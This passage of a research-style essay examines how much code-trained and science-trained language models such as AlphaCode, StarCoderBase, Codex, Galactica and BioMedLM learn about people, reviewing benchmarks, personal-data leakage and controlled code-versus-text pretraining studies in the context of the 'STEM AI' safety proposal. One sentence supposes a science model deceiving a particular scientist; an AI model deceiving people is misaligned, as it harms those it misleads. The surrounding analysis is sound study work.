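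The fine-tuning data contained very little English. The median problem in the team's dataset has 1,628 characters, so 13,328 problems come to roughly 22 MB, less than a thousandth the size of the web pages used to train GPT-2. AlphaCode must have learned most of its English from comments and names in code.

The team also tried other kinds of pretraining, using a version of the model with about one billion weights. They fine-tuned each model in almost the same way, drew 100,000 programs per problem, and counted a problem as solved if one of ten selected programs was correct.

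| Pretraining data | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 10.5% |
| Python files from GitHub | 15.5% |
| Mostly general text, with some GitHub code | 21.2% |
| GitHub files in all 12 languages | 21.5% |

With fewer programs, the code-only model led by more, 12.4% to 9.7% at 1,000 programs per problem. Pretraining on code alone did not hurt performance on a task that starts with a page of English. This doesn't prove that the two models read equally well, because the code-only model may have read worse but programmed better.

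Other experiments show that AlphaCode did use the words in the problem statement. On a selection of problems, 17.1% of its programs were correct with the original statement and 19.4% with a wordier version. When the researchers reworded the statement to ask for the opposite, only 0.1% were correct. Presumably they still checked the programs against the original problem, so a model that follows the text should fail. Across a wider set of problems, swapping seven words for synonyms reduced the share solved only slightly, from 13.5% to 12.5%, while deleting 40% of the words at random reduced it to 6.7%.

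AlphaCode's results are good evidence that it has a command of English, but almost none of that evidence concerns people. The model doesn't need to know why a character in a problem is shopping, and it does better without such details. When the researchers simplified the statements for some problems, the share of correct programs rose from 3.0% to 15.7%. Every problem in the evaluation appeared online after the team had collected its training data, so contamination is not a concern.

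Names are again a poor guide to which later models count as restricted. *Lemur* (2023) describes StarCoderPlus, a version of StarCoder trained further on web text and Wikipedia to make it better with ordinary language. It also lists CodeLlama, which is the general model Llama 2 trained further on 500 billion tokens of mostly code. High scores from either would not show what a model learns from code alone.

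### Beliefs and intentions

The argument for STEM AI depends most on whether a model can work out what somebody believes. None of the tests that Li and colleagues ran on StarCoderBase was designed to measure this, and PolyCoder's and AlphaCode's developers tested them only on programming.

The examples that Li and colleagues published contain some hints. They gave StarCoderBase the start of an issue thread in which a user, who mentions using a software library called transformers, complains that a program crashes because the graphics card has run out of memory. The model wrote a second user's reply, which begins with "Hi", denies that the library is at fault, and advises the first user to free up some memory or process less data at a time.

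The user had not blamed the library, so the reply looks like an answer to a suspicion the user hadn't stated. But the sentence "This is not an issue with X" must appear in thousands of GitHub threads, so a model could write it without representing what the first user thinks. The authors also chose this example to show what the model can do. A proper test would need invented situations that no thread covers, such as Annie's secret party for Jessica, with a control question to check that the model had followed the story.

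They also found that a long prompt with sample conversations turned StarCoder into what they call a "somewhat capable yet brittle" technical assistant, without fine-tuning for the purpose. The prompt describes the assistant as polite and emotionally aware, among other things, and the sample conversations show how it should behave. So the model could play a social role from a description and examples, though it sometimes made offensive comments and got facts wrong.

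### Particular people

Repositories contain a lot of information about individuals, mostly names and contact details. *The (ab)use of Open Source Code to Train Large Language Models* (2023) reports that code contains e-mail addresses, contact information, logged data and discussions between developers. Some of it is there by accident, and some because somebody maliciously published another person's details.

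Li and colleagues paid 1,399 crowdworkers in 35 countries to mark personal data in 12,000 files of about 50 lines each. They found 22,950 items. You can't turn this into a rate for ordinary code, because the team chose about 7,100 of the files with tools that look for such data. The breakdown is more informative than the total:

| Type | In licence notices | Invented examples | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
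| E-mail addresses | 3,141 | 1,407 | 5,470 |
| Names | 3,105 | 318 | 2,477 |
| Usernames | 503 | 328 | 780 |

The remaining items were 2,526 IP addresses, 1,702 identification codes, 598 passwords, 308 secret keys and 287 ambiguous cases. Licence notices contained the most names. People put their names there to get credit for their work, so the team thought these names might not need masking.

They then trained a detector on the marked files and used it to replace personal data in the corpus with placeholders. On test files, the detector found 98.9% of e-mail addresses, 97.4% of names, 96.0% of passwords and 80.8% of keys. It could not reliably distinguish personal data in licence notices from personal data elsewhere, so it treated both alike. Only about half of what it flagged as usernames was correct, and the team did not replace usernames in code files.

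There are several reasons to think that more got through than these percentages suggest:

- The detector's score depends on the crowdworkers' marks. When the team checked 300 files by hand, they found that the crowdworkers had caught only 89% of names.
- To avoid false alarms, the team counted something as a name only if it contained a space. A comment that mentions "Annie" would survive.
- In issue threads, the team replaced the usernames of people who took part, but not those of people whom others merely mentioned.

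The StarCoder paper acknowledges that the model may still produce personal data, but redaction probably removed most full names from the training data, including those of well-known programmers. It left the rest of what people wrote unchanged, so StarCoderBase learned from millions of arguments between people it mostly couldn't identify. It would therefore know little about individuals but would still have learned about people in general.

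*Unveiling Memorization in Code Models* (2023) examined what CodeParrot, the small model trained only on Python files, without such redaction, reproduces from its corpus. Of the 381 memorised snippets examined, 277 contained documentation, such as licence information and docstrings, and 239 contained working code. The larger of the two CodeParrot versions memorised more. The study did not count names, but Li's crowdworkers found most names in licence notices.

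The best-known results on personal data concern Codex, the OpenAI model behind the first version of GitHub Copilot. *Malicious and Unintentional Disclosure Risks in Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2025) reports that earlier researchers had obtained phone numbers, e-mail addresses, medical records, bank details and passwords from it. *Robustness, Security, Privacy, Explainability, Efficiency, and Usability of Large Language Models for Code* (2024) reports that in one study of Copilot, 43 prompts, about 8% of the total, produced private information. The researchers designed the prompts to elicit such information, so the rate in normal use should be much lower.

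Codex is poor evidence of what a model learns from code alone, however, because it started as GPT-3. A medical record that Codex produces could have come from a web page in GPT-3's training data. Because companies don't publish their training corpora, researchers search GitHub for what a model has produced. *Probing Privacy Leaks in LLM-based Code Generation via Test Generation* (2026) uses this method and treats its count as a lower bound. A match shows that the information is on GitHub, but the model could still have learned it elsewhere.

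That paper takes its categories from CodexLeaks, a 2023 study by Niu and colleagues, but drops some, including gender, education and social media, because they rarely appear in code or in leaks from code models. If that is right, a model trained on repositories may be able to produce a stranger's e-mail address but not the name of the school they attended.

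## What do models trained on scientific papers know about people?

Galactica, a science model Meta released in 2022, gets most exam questions on sociology right and prefers stereotypes about as often as the code model StarCoderBase does. On tests of what people mean, believe or find acceptable, it mostly does little better than guessing, but so do the general models Meta compared it with. It isn't clear how much Galactica learned about people from scientific papers, because its training data also included Wikipedia and thousands of ready-made questions about everyday life.

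### Hints, jokes and moral judgements

*Galactica* reports results on 57 BIG-bench tasks, most of which have nothing to do with science. The largest Galactica, with 120 billion weights, averaged 45.3%, counting every task equally. OPT, Meta's general model with 175 billion weights, averaged 42.6%. BLOOM, a general model of about the same size that volunteers built to work in 46 languages, averaged 42.2%. Even the Galactica with 30 billion weights averaged 42.7%. The developers called this surprising, since they had designed the model to trade general ability for scientific ability, and they credited the quality of their corpus.

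The 57 tasks include physics questions and logic puzzles, so the average is a poor measure of what a model knows about people. The twelve tasks below are the closest to figurative language and social understanding, though the choice is a matter of judgement. Scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Task | Galactica | OPT | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicatures | 69.9 | 49.6 | 53.7 |
| Intent recognition | 89.5 | 79.2 | 89.5 |
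| Irony identification | 59.6 | 49.5 | 63.6 |
| Epistemic reasoning | 53.0 | 43.5 | 61.2 |
| Causal judgement | 51.1 | 55.3 | 54.7 |
| Moral permissibility | 49.7 | 54.4 | 57.0 |
| Metaphors | 49.1 | 57.5 | 61.5 |
| Sarcasm | 48.6 | 41.4 | 47.0 |
| Dark humour | 46.3 | 48.8 | 51.3 |
| Understanding fables | 20.1 | 19.6 | 24.9 |
| English proverbs | 17.7 | 20.6 | 26.5 |
| Figures of speech | 15.3 | 13.6 | 22.0 |
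| Average | 47.5 | 44.4 | 51.1 |

BLOOM did at least as well as Galactica on ten of the twelve tasks about people. On the other 45 tasks, Galactica averaged about 44.7%, OPT 42.1% and BLOOM 39.8%. So Galactica's lead over BLOOM comes from tasks that are mostly about other subjects, such as physics, where Galactica scored 65.5% and BLOOM 54.2%.

Most of the twelve tasks offer two options, so guessing gets about 50%, and many of the scores are close to that. Some of the question sets are also very small. The scores for figures of speech are consistent with a set of 59 questions, of which Galactica got nine right and OPT eight.

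The exception is implicatures, a task in which a model has to decide whether an indirect reply means yes or no. If someone asks Annie whether she is staying for dinner and she says that her last train leaves at six, she means no, but you have to work out why she mentioned the train to see that. Galactica's score of 69.9% on this task is the best evidence that a mostly scientific corpus can teach a model something about what people intend.

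Galactica's training corpus also included 9,333 questions from BoolQ, a yes-or-no reading set. That training can't be the whole explanation, because Galactica scored 49.7% on the moral permissibility task, which also takes yes-or-no answers and asks what most people would find acceptable.

In intent recognition, a model sorts requests to a digital assistant, such as to play a song or book a table, so the task has little to do with motives despite its name.

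The epistemic reasoning task, which comes closer to the ability that matters most for STEM AI, tests whether a model can tell if one statement about somebody's beliefs follows from another. For example, if Jessica thinks that Annie is baking a cake, does Jessica think that Annie is baking something? Galactica got 53.0%, and the 30-billion-weight version got 40.1%, which is below the 50% expected from random guessing. Even a perfect score would show only that a model understands the logic of sentences about belief, not that it could predict what Jessica will do when she believes something false.

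### Everyday reasoning, with practice questions

Galactica did much better than the general models on several tests of everyday reasoning:

- TimeDial asks which date or length of time fits a gap in a conversation. Galactica got 40.8%, BLOOM 24.4% and OPT 22.2%.
- CRASS asks what would have happened if events had gone differently. Galactica got 52.3%, OPT 34.1% and BLOOM 31.8%, though the scores fit a set of only 44 questions.
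- A task on physical intuition gave Galactica 58.0%, OPT 42.0% and BLOOM 37.0%.

These results may not show that scientific text teaches common sense, because Galactica's corpus also included task prompts. Most of the prompts were about chemistry, but the rest included 9,644 questions from CommonsenseQA, 29,502 from a reading exam called RACE, and 18,246 prompts from Wizard of Wikipedia, a set of conversations about Wikipedia topics.

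The CommonsenseQA questions make up only about 660,000 of the 106 billion tokens in Galactica's corpus, but they could still have affected its results. RoBERTa seems to have learned a good deal of Serbian grammar from about a million stray tokens, and Galactica was trained on its corpus for more than four passes. The prompts may also have taught Galactica how to answer multiple-choice questions in general. As far as the comparison shows, OPT and BLOOM weren't deliberately trained on such prompts.

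Galactica's developers left the BIG-bench prompt style out of pretraining, so the model had not practised the exact format of the test. They concede that they did not separate the effect of the prompts they did include from that of the scientific corpus, which they say is necessary to find out whether a scientific corpus alone can produce general language ability. The obvious way to do this is to train the same model again without the prompts.

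### Exams about society

Galactica averages about 55% across the 57 MMLU subjects. Corrected for guessing, its score is about 40%, compared with 12% for StarCoderBase, which has about an eighth as many weights.

OPT and BLOOM are poor yardsticks here. Both scored 0.0% in jurisprudence, a subject with 108 questions and four options each. Pure guessing would get about 27 right, so something must have gone wrong in the evaluation. DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion weights, and Chinchilla, with 70 billion, make a better comparison:

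| Subject | Galactica | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school psychology | 74.3 | 81.8 | 86.6 |
| Sociology | 72.6 | 84.1 | 91.0 |
| World religions | 64.9 | 84.2 | 87.7 |
| Human sexuality | 58.8 | 67.2 | 86.3 |
| Moral disputes | 56.6 | 66.8 | 77.5 |
| Professional psychology | 56.5 | 68.1 | 75.7 |
| Moral scenarios | 24.2 | 40.2 | 36.5 |

Galactica scored well below Chinchilla on all of these, though it did better in college mathematics, by 43.0% to 32.0%. Some of the gap may be because Galactica saw no worked examples, while the other two saw five. Even so, Galactica knew a fair amount about people. Its sociology score of 72.6% means that it knew about 63% of the answers, after correcting for guessing.

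Galactica's six best subjects were marketing, US foreign policy, high school psychology, sociology, high school world history and international law. This is a strange list for a science model, which scored only 33.8% in high school physics. These subjects came out on top partly because their exams are easy for language models, and Chinchilla scored above 85% on all six.

The developers even left out some of the relevant papers. Semantic Scholar, a large index of research, supplied 18 billion of the 88 billion tokens of full-text papers. The developers dropped its papers in psychology, sociology, economics, history, political science, philosophy and a few other fields because they doubted the quality. They also dropped journals with words like "law" or "religion" in their names.

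The model did well in sociology anyway. Wikipedia contributed 5 billion tokens, and the corpus also included textbooks, lecture notes, medical papers and a question-and-answer site on cognitive science. The developers were trying to select good papers, not limit what the model learned, so this was not a proper test of filtering. But it illustrates how little a filter achieves when it covers only one of many sources.

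Leaked test questions don't explain the scores either. The developers searched the corpus for any 13 consecutive words or tokens from a test question, removed the matching questions from the test, and scored the model again. Sociology lost one of its 201 questions, and the score rose slightly, to 73.0%. US history lost more than half of its 204 questions, probably because the questions quote old documents, but the score barely changed.

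Moral scenarios is the only subject in the table on which Galactica scored at chance, over 895 questions. Each question gives two short accounts of what somebody did and asks which, if either, describes something clearly wrong. Gopher and Chinchilla scored only somewhat higher, so the question format may explain the low scores as much as ignorance of morals does.

### Stereotypes, insults and popular myths

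On CrowS-Pairs, where 50 means no preference for stereotypes, Galactica scored 60.5. OPT scored 69.5 and text-davinci-002, a later version of GPT-3, scored 67.2.

| Category | Galactica | OPT | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | 51.6 | 62.9 | 61.6 |
| Gender | 51.9 | 65.7 | 62.6 |
| Physical appearance | 58.7 | 76.2 | 74.6 |
| Race | 59.9 | 68.6 | 64.7 |
| Socioeconomic status | 65.7 | 76.2 | 73.8 |
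| Disability | 66.7 | 76.7 | 76.7 |
| Religion | 67.6 | 68.6 | 73.3 |
| Age | 69.0 | 67.8 | 64.4 |
| Sexual orientation | 77.4 | 78.6 | 76.2 |

Galactica's developers note that its scores are lower except on age and sexual orientation. The three models are nearly tied on sexual orientation, where their scores are consistent with preferring the stereotype in 65, 66 and 64 of 84 pairs.

Results on StereoSet were similar. Galactica chose the stereotype 56.2% of the time, compared with 59.9% for OPT and 60.8% for text-davinci-002. Galactica's language score was about the same as OPT's (75.0 and 74.8), so worse English doesn't explain why it chose the stereotype less often.

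Both tests measure preference, so they don't show that Galactica knows fewer stereotypes than OPT. A model could learn thoroughly from a thousand psychology papers that people associate nursing with women. But those papers describe the stereotype without endorsing it, so training on them would do little to make the model rate a sentence about a female nurse as more likely than one about a male nurse, and the model may well score near 50.

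The developers think OPT probably scored higher because it was trained partly on Reddit, where people tend to voice stereotypes instead of studying them. Two models can know the same stereotype and differ only in how often their training text took it for granted. Finding out what a model knows would take a more direct test, such as having it complete the sentence "A common stereotype about nurses is that they are". A model that knew no stereotypes would score about 50 in every category, and Galactica's scores on sexual orientation, age and religion are far from that.

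Galactica's developers gave it and other models 5,000 openings from RealToxicityPrompts, sampled 25 continuations of each, and scored their toxicity with an automatic classifier. Galactica's continuations were much less toxic than the other models', even when the opening was offensive, as you would expect of a model that learned to write like a scientist.

TruthfulQA has 817 questions on health, law, finance and other subjects, and many of them invite a popular but false answer. Galactica picked the true answer 26% of the time, compared with 21% for OPT and 19% for BLOOM. Galactica's developers concluded that bad data can't be the only reason language models do poorly on this test.

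Galactica's score is hard to interpret as a measure of what it knows about people. A model can fail because it has learned the myths that people believe, or because it is guessing. The three smallest Galactica models all scored 19%, which looks a lot like guessing.

### Who wrote what

Scientific papers name their authors, and Galactica's developers kept the names in. A citation in the corpus consists of a paper's title followed by an author's surname, such as "Long Short-Term Memory, Hochreiter". They then tested whether the model could supply the right citation at a given point in a text:

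- For 644 methods and datasets from machine learning, it named the paper that introduced them 51.9% of the time.
- For 110 concepts from other fields, it got 69.1%.
- For 1,869 citations taken from the middle of real papers, it got 36.6%.

The best search tool in the comparison got 30.9%, 17.3% and 8.2%. So Galactica has learned a lot about who wrote what, but this knowledge links a surname to a title and need not include anything else about the person.

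Accuracy also depends on how well known the work is. In a separate experiment, a version with 6.7 billion weights was right about 13.8% of the methods that the dataset mentioned only once, and 78.6% of those it mentioned at least 500 times. For the methods mentioned once, 54.5% of its answers were made up.

de Wynter, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *An Evaluation on Large Language Model Outputs*, looked at what happens when a model writes freely. They had nine models write 75 texts each, from prompts such as the opening of a Dickens novel or the words "Lemon meringue pie", and checked the results by hand. They used the 30-billion-weight Galactica. Of its texts, 31.1% contained names, e-mail addresses or websites of real people, and 73.3% contained factual errors. Both were the highest rates among the nine models, whose averages were 15.4% and 46.4%. One of its texts put the size of the entire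 internet at 105 gigabytes.

These figures include names that are common knowledge, unless the prompt had led the model to mention them, and cases where a model credited somebody with work they had not done, so they don't measure leaks of private information. The breakdown by prompt type is rough because there were only 15 prompts of each type. Real people turned up in three of Galactica's 15 texts on scientific subjects (20.0%) and in five of the 15 that began with a famous opening line (33.3%).

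A model trained on scientific papers could be quite bad at deceiving a particular scientist, because much of what it writes about that scientist would be wrong.

### From proteins to English

Galactica can also predict English keywords that describe a protein, such as "cell membrane" or "ion transport", from its amino acid sequence alone. On 5,456 sequences kept out of training, its predictions got an F1 score of 48.7% against the keywords in the UniProt database. F1 is the measure of overlap that CoQA also uses.

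The English comes from the annotations in about 550,000 UniProt records. In about half of these records, the developers put the sequence first so that the model would learn to describe a sequence. They put it last in the others.

Galactica seems to annotate proteins by finding similar sequences in its training data and reusing their keywords, as its developers suspect. The 30-billion-weight version got every keyword right for an African elephant protein, and its training data contained a horse protein that was 91.8% similar. On a set of proteins less similar to those in training, the largest model's F1 score fell to 21.9%. So the sequences act as an index to sentences that biologists wrote, and there is no sign that Galactica learned any English from the sequences.

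### Models that learned from medical papers alone

A model that learned only from papers, without Wikipedia or practice questions, would be better evidence than Galactica, and BioMedLM comes close. Bolton, Venigalla and colleagues (*BioMedLM*, 2024) trained it from scratch on abstracts and articles from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. The model has 2.7 billion weights. Its corpus had plenty of English, with 34.6 billion tokens compared with about 28 billion for RoBERTa.

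Bolton and colleagues tested it only on medical questions, and only after fine-tuning. They compared it with GPT-Neo, a general model of the same size trained on the Pile, which they also fine-tuned. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | BioMedLM | GPT-Neo |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA, from the US medical licensing exam | 50.3 | 37.7 |
| PubMedQA, questions about research abstracts | 74.4 | 66.1 |
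| BioASQ, yes-or-no questions on biomedical passages | 95.7 | 67.1 |

A typical four-option MedQA question describes a patient, so a model has to follow a short story about a person to answer it. But BioMedLM could have learned to read these stories from fine-tuning, which included about 10,000 of them. Its score is good evidence of medical knowledge but weak evidence of knowledge about motives or everyday life.

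Bolton and colleagues also fine-tuned BioMedLM to answer patients' questions. When asked about arthritis, it generated the sentence "Your healthcare provider will recommend the treatment that's right for you". The tone seems suited to what patients want to hear, but it almost certainly came from the fine-tuning data, more than 53,000 questions and answers from FAQ pages and Wikipedia. Bolton and colleagues say that the model was not well suited to answering questions before fine-tuning, because it had learned to reproduce the text of articles.

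They also report medical-task results for two other PubMed models, PubMedBERT and BioGPT. PubMedBERT, a masked model, did substantially better on these tasks than similar models. BioGPT, which has 1.5 billion weights, scored 81.0% on PubMedQA with the help of extra training data.

Of four MMLU exams, BioMedLM did worst on college biology. Bolton and colleagues attribute this to the difference between college courses and formal research articles. Similarly, Galactica was weak in high school subjects, and its developers think this is because its corpus, which was mostly papers, biased it towards graduate-level knowledge.

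Papers probably tend to leave out what their readers already know, especially common sense. A paper on heart disease might report that patients who live alone recover more slowly, but it won't explain that people who live alone often like to have visitors. You might therefore expect a model that learned only from papers to have good English, a fair knowledge of social statistics and weak common sense. This is a guess, but anyone could check it by downloading BioMedLM and testing it on CommonsenseQA or StereoSet without fine-tuning.

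### Science models since Galactica

More recent work tends to start from general models. *Data Darwinism Part I* (2026) studies what scientific data contributes by using it to continue training models that already have general reasoning ability. As with Codex, this can't show what the technical data teaches on its own.

Galactica's lead over general models also looks dated. *SciTrust 2.0* (2025) compared general-purpose models from industry with models specialised in science. All but one of the general-purpose models consistently outperformed the specialised ones on multiple-choice science questions, and the gap was wider on tests of logical reasoning. A developer who just wants a good science model now has little reason to restrict the corpus, so anyone who wants to know what a large modern model would learn from papers alone would probably have to train one.

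## Does code itself teach everyday reasoning, or does the text around it?

Controlled experiments suggest that training on code helps a model reason and keep track of things, while facts about everyday life come mostly from text. But the code in these experiments included comments and English names, so the results can't show whether the programs or the words inside them made the difference. This matters to anyone who wants to build something like STEM AI, because deleting comments won't keep a model from learning about everyday life if programs alone can teach it.

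### A birthday cake in Python

The strongest claim for code comes from Madaan, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models of Code are Few-Shot Commonsense Learners*. They worked on commonsense tasks where the answer is a graph, meaning a set of items joined by arrows. In one task, a model gets a goal, such as serving pot pies on a plate, and has to work out the steps and which steps come before which. Earlier researchers had asked models to write such graphs as flat lists of arrows, which look like very little of the text on the web. Madaan and colleagues asked for Python instead, because a code model has processed a lot of it. Here is an invented example in their layout:

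```python
class Tree:
    goal = "take Grandma a birthday cake"

    def __init__(self):
        # nodes
        bake_cake = Node()
        buy_candles = Node()
        put_candles_on_cake = Node()
        take_cake_to_grandma = Node()
        # edges
        bake_cake.children = [put_candles_on_cake]
        buy_candles.children = [put_candles_on_cake]
        put_candles_on_cake.children = [take_cake_to_grandma]
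```

The prompt contains 15 finished classes for other goals, followed by the top of a new class with only the goal filled in. The model writes the rest. Each node in a class is a step, and its "children" are the steps that follow it. The researchers convert the new class back into a graph and compare it with a reference graph.

To write a Python program for making a birthday cake, a model has to know that the candles go on after baking, because they would melt in the oven. Python's rules don't help with that, since the program runs just as well with the two steps swapped. The everyday knowledge is in the English names and in the order of the steps.

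Madaan and colleagues used three sets of tasks:

- **Plans:** the model writes a whole plan for a goal, or gets the steps in random order and only draws the arrows.
- **Processes:** the model reads a description of something like photosynthesis and gives the location of the water, light and carbon dioxide after each step.
- **Arguments:** the model gets an opinion, such as that factory farming should not be banned, and an argument, such as that it feeds millions. It draws a graph that uses the argument to support or counter the opinion.

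They gave the Python version to code-davinci-002, the latest Codex model in June 2022. For comparison, they gave a plain text version to two other OpenAI models, text-curie-001 and the much stronger text-davinci-002. Scores in the table are out of 100.

| Task | text-curie-001 | text-davinci-002 | Codex with Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans: arrows (F1) | 10.6 | 48.9 | 56.2 |
| Processes (F1) | 36.1 | 58.0 | 63.0 |
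| Arguments: valid graph | 5.0 | 23.6 | 45.2 |
| Arguments: right side of the debate | 1.3 | 10.8 | 23.7 |

Codex had the best score in every row. It also beat Google's T5 at drawing arrows when T5 was fine-tuned on 100 plans (51.9), but not when T5 was fine-tuned on 1,000 (60.2) or about 4,000 (75.7).

The results for writing whole plans were closer. Codex's wording overlapped slightly more with the reference plans, but text-davinci-002 got the shape of the graph right more often, 64% of the time to Codex's 53%. Three of the researchers also compared 20 pairs of graphs without knowing which model had produced which. On the correctness of plans, they preferred Codex 26.7% of the time and text-davinci-002 23.3%, and had no preference in the other half. On arguments, they preferred Codex 38.3% of the time and text-davinci-002 18.3%.

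### The model or the format?

Codex had two advantages in these comparisons, since it was a code model and it answered in Python. To separate them, Madaan and colleagues also tried Codex with plain text and text-davinci-002 with Python. These are the F1 scores for drawing the arrows in a plan:

| | Plain text | Python |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 43.1 | 49.3 |
| Codex | 44.5 | 56.5 |

Most of Codex's lead appeared only when it could answer in Python. With plain text, it was only 1.4 points better than the other model. You would expect a bigger gap if Codex had learned a lot more about how people bake cakes.

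The result was different on the argument task, where Codex did better than text-davinci-002 with both plain text and Python. On the measure of whether a graph takes the right side, Codex scored 18.2 with plain text and 23.7 with Python, while text-davinci-002 scored 7.1 and 15.4.

Some details make the size of these effects uncertain. The plain-text score for text-davinci-002 is 43.1 in this comparison but 48.9 in the main results, for what looks like the same setup. With the higher figure, text-davinci-002 beat Codex on plain text and gained almost nothing from switching to Python. The layout of the Python also mattered. For arguments, one layout gave Codex only 16.0, less than it got with plain text. The best layout put the whole graph inside a quoted string, so it was hardly code. When the researchers chose worked examples that resembled the new goal, Codex's score for arrows rose from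 56.5 to 65.7, an increase larger than its lead over text-davinci-002.

A more serious problem is that text-davinci-002 may not have been a separate text model. According to *GPT is something really wide*, a secondary source, OpenAI described it as a version of code-davinci-002 fine-tuned on text. If so, Madaan and colleagues compared Codex with a model derived from it. Both models would have learned from the same code, so the gap between them couldn't show what code teaches.

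Codex had also learned from ordinary text, since Chen and colleagues built the first version from GPT-3. Madaan and colleagues note that OpenAI's documentation doesn't fully describe the training corpus of a later version, code-davinci-002. When they measured how well each model predicted the text of 30 Wikipedia pages, code-davinci-002 did worse than text-davinci-002 but clearly better than text-curie-001, so it was good at ordinary prose.

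Madaan and colleagues write that the everyday reasoning tasks they study rely on knowledge learned from natural language and also require the model to produce complex structures. They claim that code models are better at producing those structures, not that code taught Codex the everyday knowledge.

*Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026), a paper on how small language models use software tools, uses token frequencies to explain why training on code helps with structured output. Braces, quotation marks and colons are among the most common tokens in code but are rare in web prose, so a model trained mostly on prose gives them low probabilities, which makes every step of a structured answer harder. Models also learn from code that brackets must close and quotation marks must pair, because it contains billions of examples with almost no exceptions. The paper applies the same explanation to the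 gains on structured commonsense tasks. On this account, Codex has learned no more about cakes than a text model has, but it can more easily put what it has learned into the required form.

### Mixing code and text in fixed amounts

To find out what code contributes, you need models that differ only in how much code they learned from. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, trained such models from scratch, each with about 374 million weights. Their text was a filtered crawl of English web pages, and their code came from public GitHub repositories. They mixed the two in two ways:

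- **Fixed total:** every model was trained on 132 billion tokens, of which between 0% and 90% were code. At 90%, that leaves only about 13 billion tokens of text.
- **Fixed text:** every model was trained on 132 billion tokens of text, and the researchers added code until it made up as much as half the corpus. The total is 132 billion divided by (1 − *m*), where *m* is the share of code. At 20% code, for example, it is 165 billion tokens, and at 50% it is 264 billion.

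Each design covers a weakness of the other. With the total fixed, a score may fall simply because the model had too little text, and with the text fixed, it may rise simply because the model had more data. The researchers therefore also trained models on text alone, using the same larger totals as in the second design. They repeated each mixture with five random starting points.

They then fitted a straight line to each test's scores. The table shows how many percentage points the line rises or falls as the share of code goes from 0% to 100%. No model was trained on code alone, and the fixed-text mixtures stop at 50% code, so the largest change in those experiments was about half the number shown in that column.

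| Test | Fixed total | Fixed text |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic with five-digit numbers | +12.1 | +39.7 |
| Arithmetic with one-digit numbers | +6.2 | +17.2 |
| Turning sentences into formal notation | +14.7 | +16.5 |
| Turning active sentences into passive ones | −41.6 | −26.3 |
| Finding the meaning that related words share | −9.3 | −4.9 |
| General knowledge | −8.4 | −9.7 |
| Reasoning about fantasy situations | −4.7 | −6.2 |
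| Understanding indirect answers | −1.3 | +0.6 |

In the notation test, a model translates a sentence like "A hedgehog ate the cake on the bed" into a formula that records who ate what. The test sentences use grammatical patterns in places where the model never saw them during fine-tuning. The table shows results for a version with simplified formulas. With the original, more complicated formulas, the models got almost none right, and code added less than one point. For the simplified version, the fitted line starts at about 19% correct with no code and reaches about 32% when the total is fixed and 90% of it is code. The line for the text-only models slopes slightly down, so extra text didn't help in the same way.

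Code might help on this test just by teaching the model to close its brackets, since a formula with a missing bracket is wrong. Petty and colleagues counted how often the brackets balanced, and code noticeably improved the rate in only one of eight comparisons. They conclude that the models had become better at working out which noun goes where. The result suggests that code teaches more than punctuation, but it doesn't refute the token-level account in *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open*, since Petty's models had been fine-tuned on thousands of formulas and could have learned to close brackets from those.

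Training on code hurt performance on a task with English answers, in which models had to turn sentences like "our vultures admired her walrus above some zebra" into the passive. When the total amount of training data was fixed, the fitted score fell from 89% with no code to about 52% with 90% code. When the amount of text was fixed and code made up 50% of the data, the fitted score was about 64%, compared with about 82% for models trained on the same total amount of data, all of it text. The models got worse at English grammar even with the same amount of English to learn from. Petty and colleagues suspect that models lean less towards the patterns of human language as text becomes a smaller share of their training data.

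The general knowledge questions are very easy, such as how many legs a horse has. Models trained with no code got only about 24% right, and with the text held fixed, the fitted line drops to about 19% when half the training data is code. These models are very small, and it is hard to say much about everyday knowledge when they score this low on such easy questions.

The two tests closest to reasoning about people, on fantasy scenarios and indirect answers, are even less useful. One fantasy question is whether the devil has any control over a soul that was sold to him but lost in the mail. The models scored about 55% on the fantasy test and about 52% on indirect answers. The sample questions for both have yes-or-no answers, so these scores are close to guessing and adding code couldn't lower them much.

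Petty and colleagues conclude that code helps on balance, which goes a little further than their statistics support. With the total amount of training data fixed, code made results across the multiple-choice tasks more spread out and improved the best quarter of them. Both effects were statistically significant, but the change in the average was not.

### Facts fall faster than reasoning

Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025), in *To Code, or Not to Code?*, ran a similar experiment at Cohere, an AI company. They trained six models with 470 million weights on 200 billion tokens each, varying the share of code from 0% to 100%. They took the code from The Stack, the collection that StarCoder's developers used, and removed GitHub and the question site Stack Exchange from the training text.

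They measured world knowledge with two sets of factual questions. Compared with the model trained on no code, the score was 3.4% lower at 25% code, 31% lower at 75%, and 86% lower at 100%. All their percentages are relative, so a fall from 20 to 10 counts as 50%. The team attributed the 86% drop to the lack of any source for the required facts in the corpus.

The measure of reasoning in ordinary language averages scores on tests such as answering questions, completing sentences and working out what a pronoun refers to. The best model was trained on 25% code and scored 3.4% higher than the one trained on none. The benefit held up to 75% code, but the model trained only on code scored 18.3% lower than the one trained only on text.

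The 18.3% loss and the 86% figure aren't comparable. On a test with two options, where guessing scores 50%, a model that drops from 61% to 50% loses only 18% of its score but all of its ability. Aryabumi and colleagues kept only tests on which every model beat guessing, so the code-only model had some ability left, but its ability was probably much more than a fifth below the text model's.

The team's strongest evidence that code helps reasoning comes from training in two stages. One model learned from 200 billion tokens of code, a fifth of it markup such as Markdown and HTML, and then from 200 billion tokens that were 90% text. Another learned from 400 billion tokens of text. The first model saw less than half as much text but scored 8.8% higher on reasoning and roughly 14% lower on world knowledge. Developers who want a model to reason about everyday situations can apparently replace much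 of its training text with code, but the model will know fewer facts.

Training on code doesn't have to reduce a model's world knowledge. A model trained first on half code and half text, then mostly on text, beat the text-only model by 4.1% on world knowledge and 8.2% on reasoning. The trends were the same in larger models with 2.8 billion weights. Petty and colleagues and Aryabumi and colleagues both attribute world knowledge to text, and both found that a moderate amount of code helps with some kinds of reasoning, though Petty's gains were in arithmetic and formal notation, not everyday situations.

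### Keeping track of what is in the box

Code might plausibly teach a model to keep track of how things change. A programmer who writes `visitors = 3` and later `visitors = visitors + 1` has to remember that there are now four. A model that predicts code has to do something similar. Following a story also requires tracking changes, because characters move around, pick things up and put them down.

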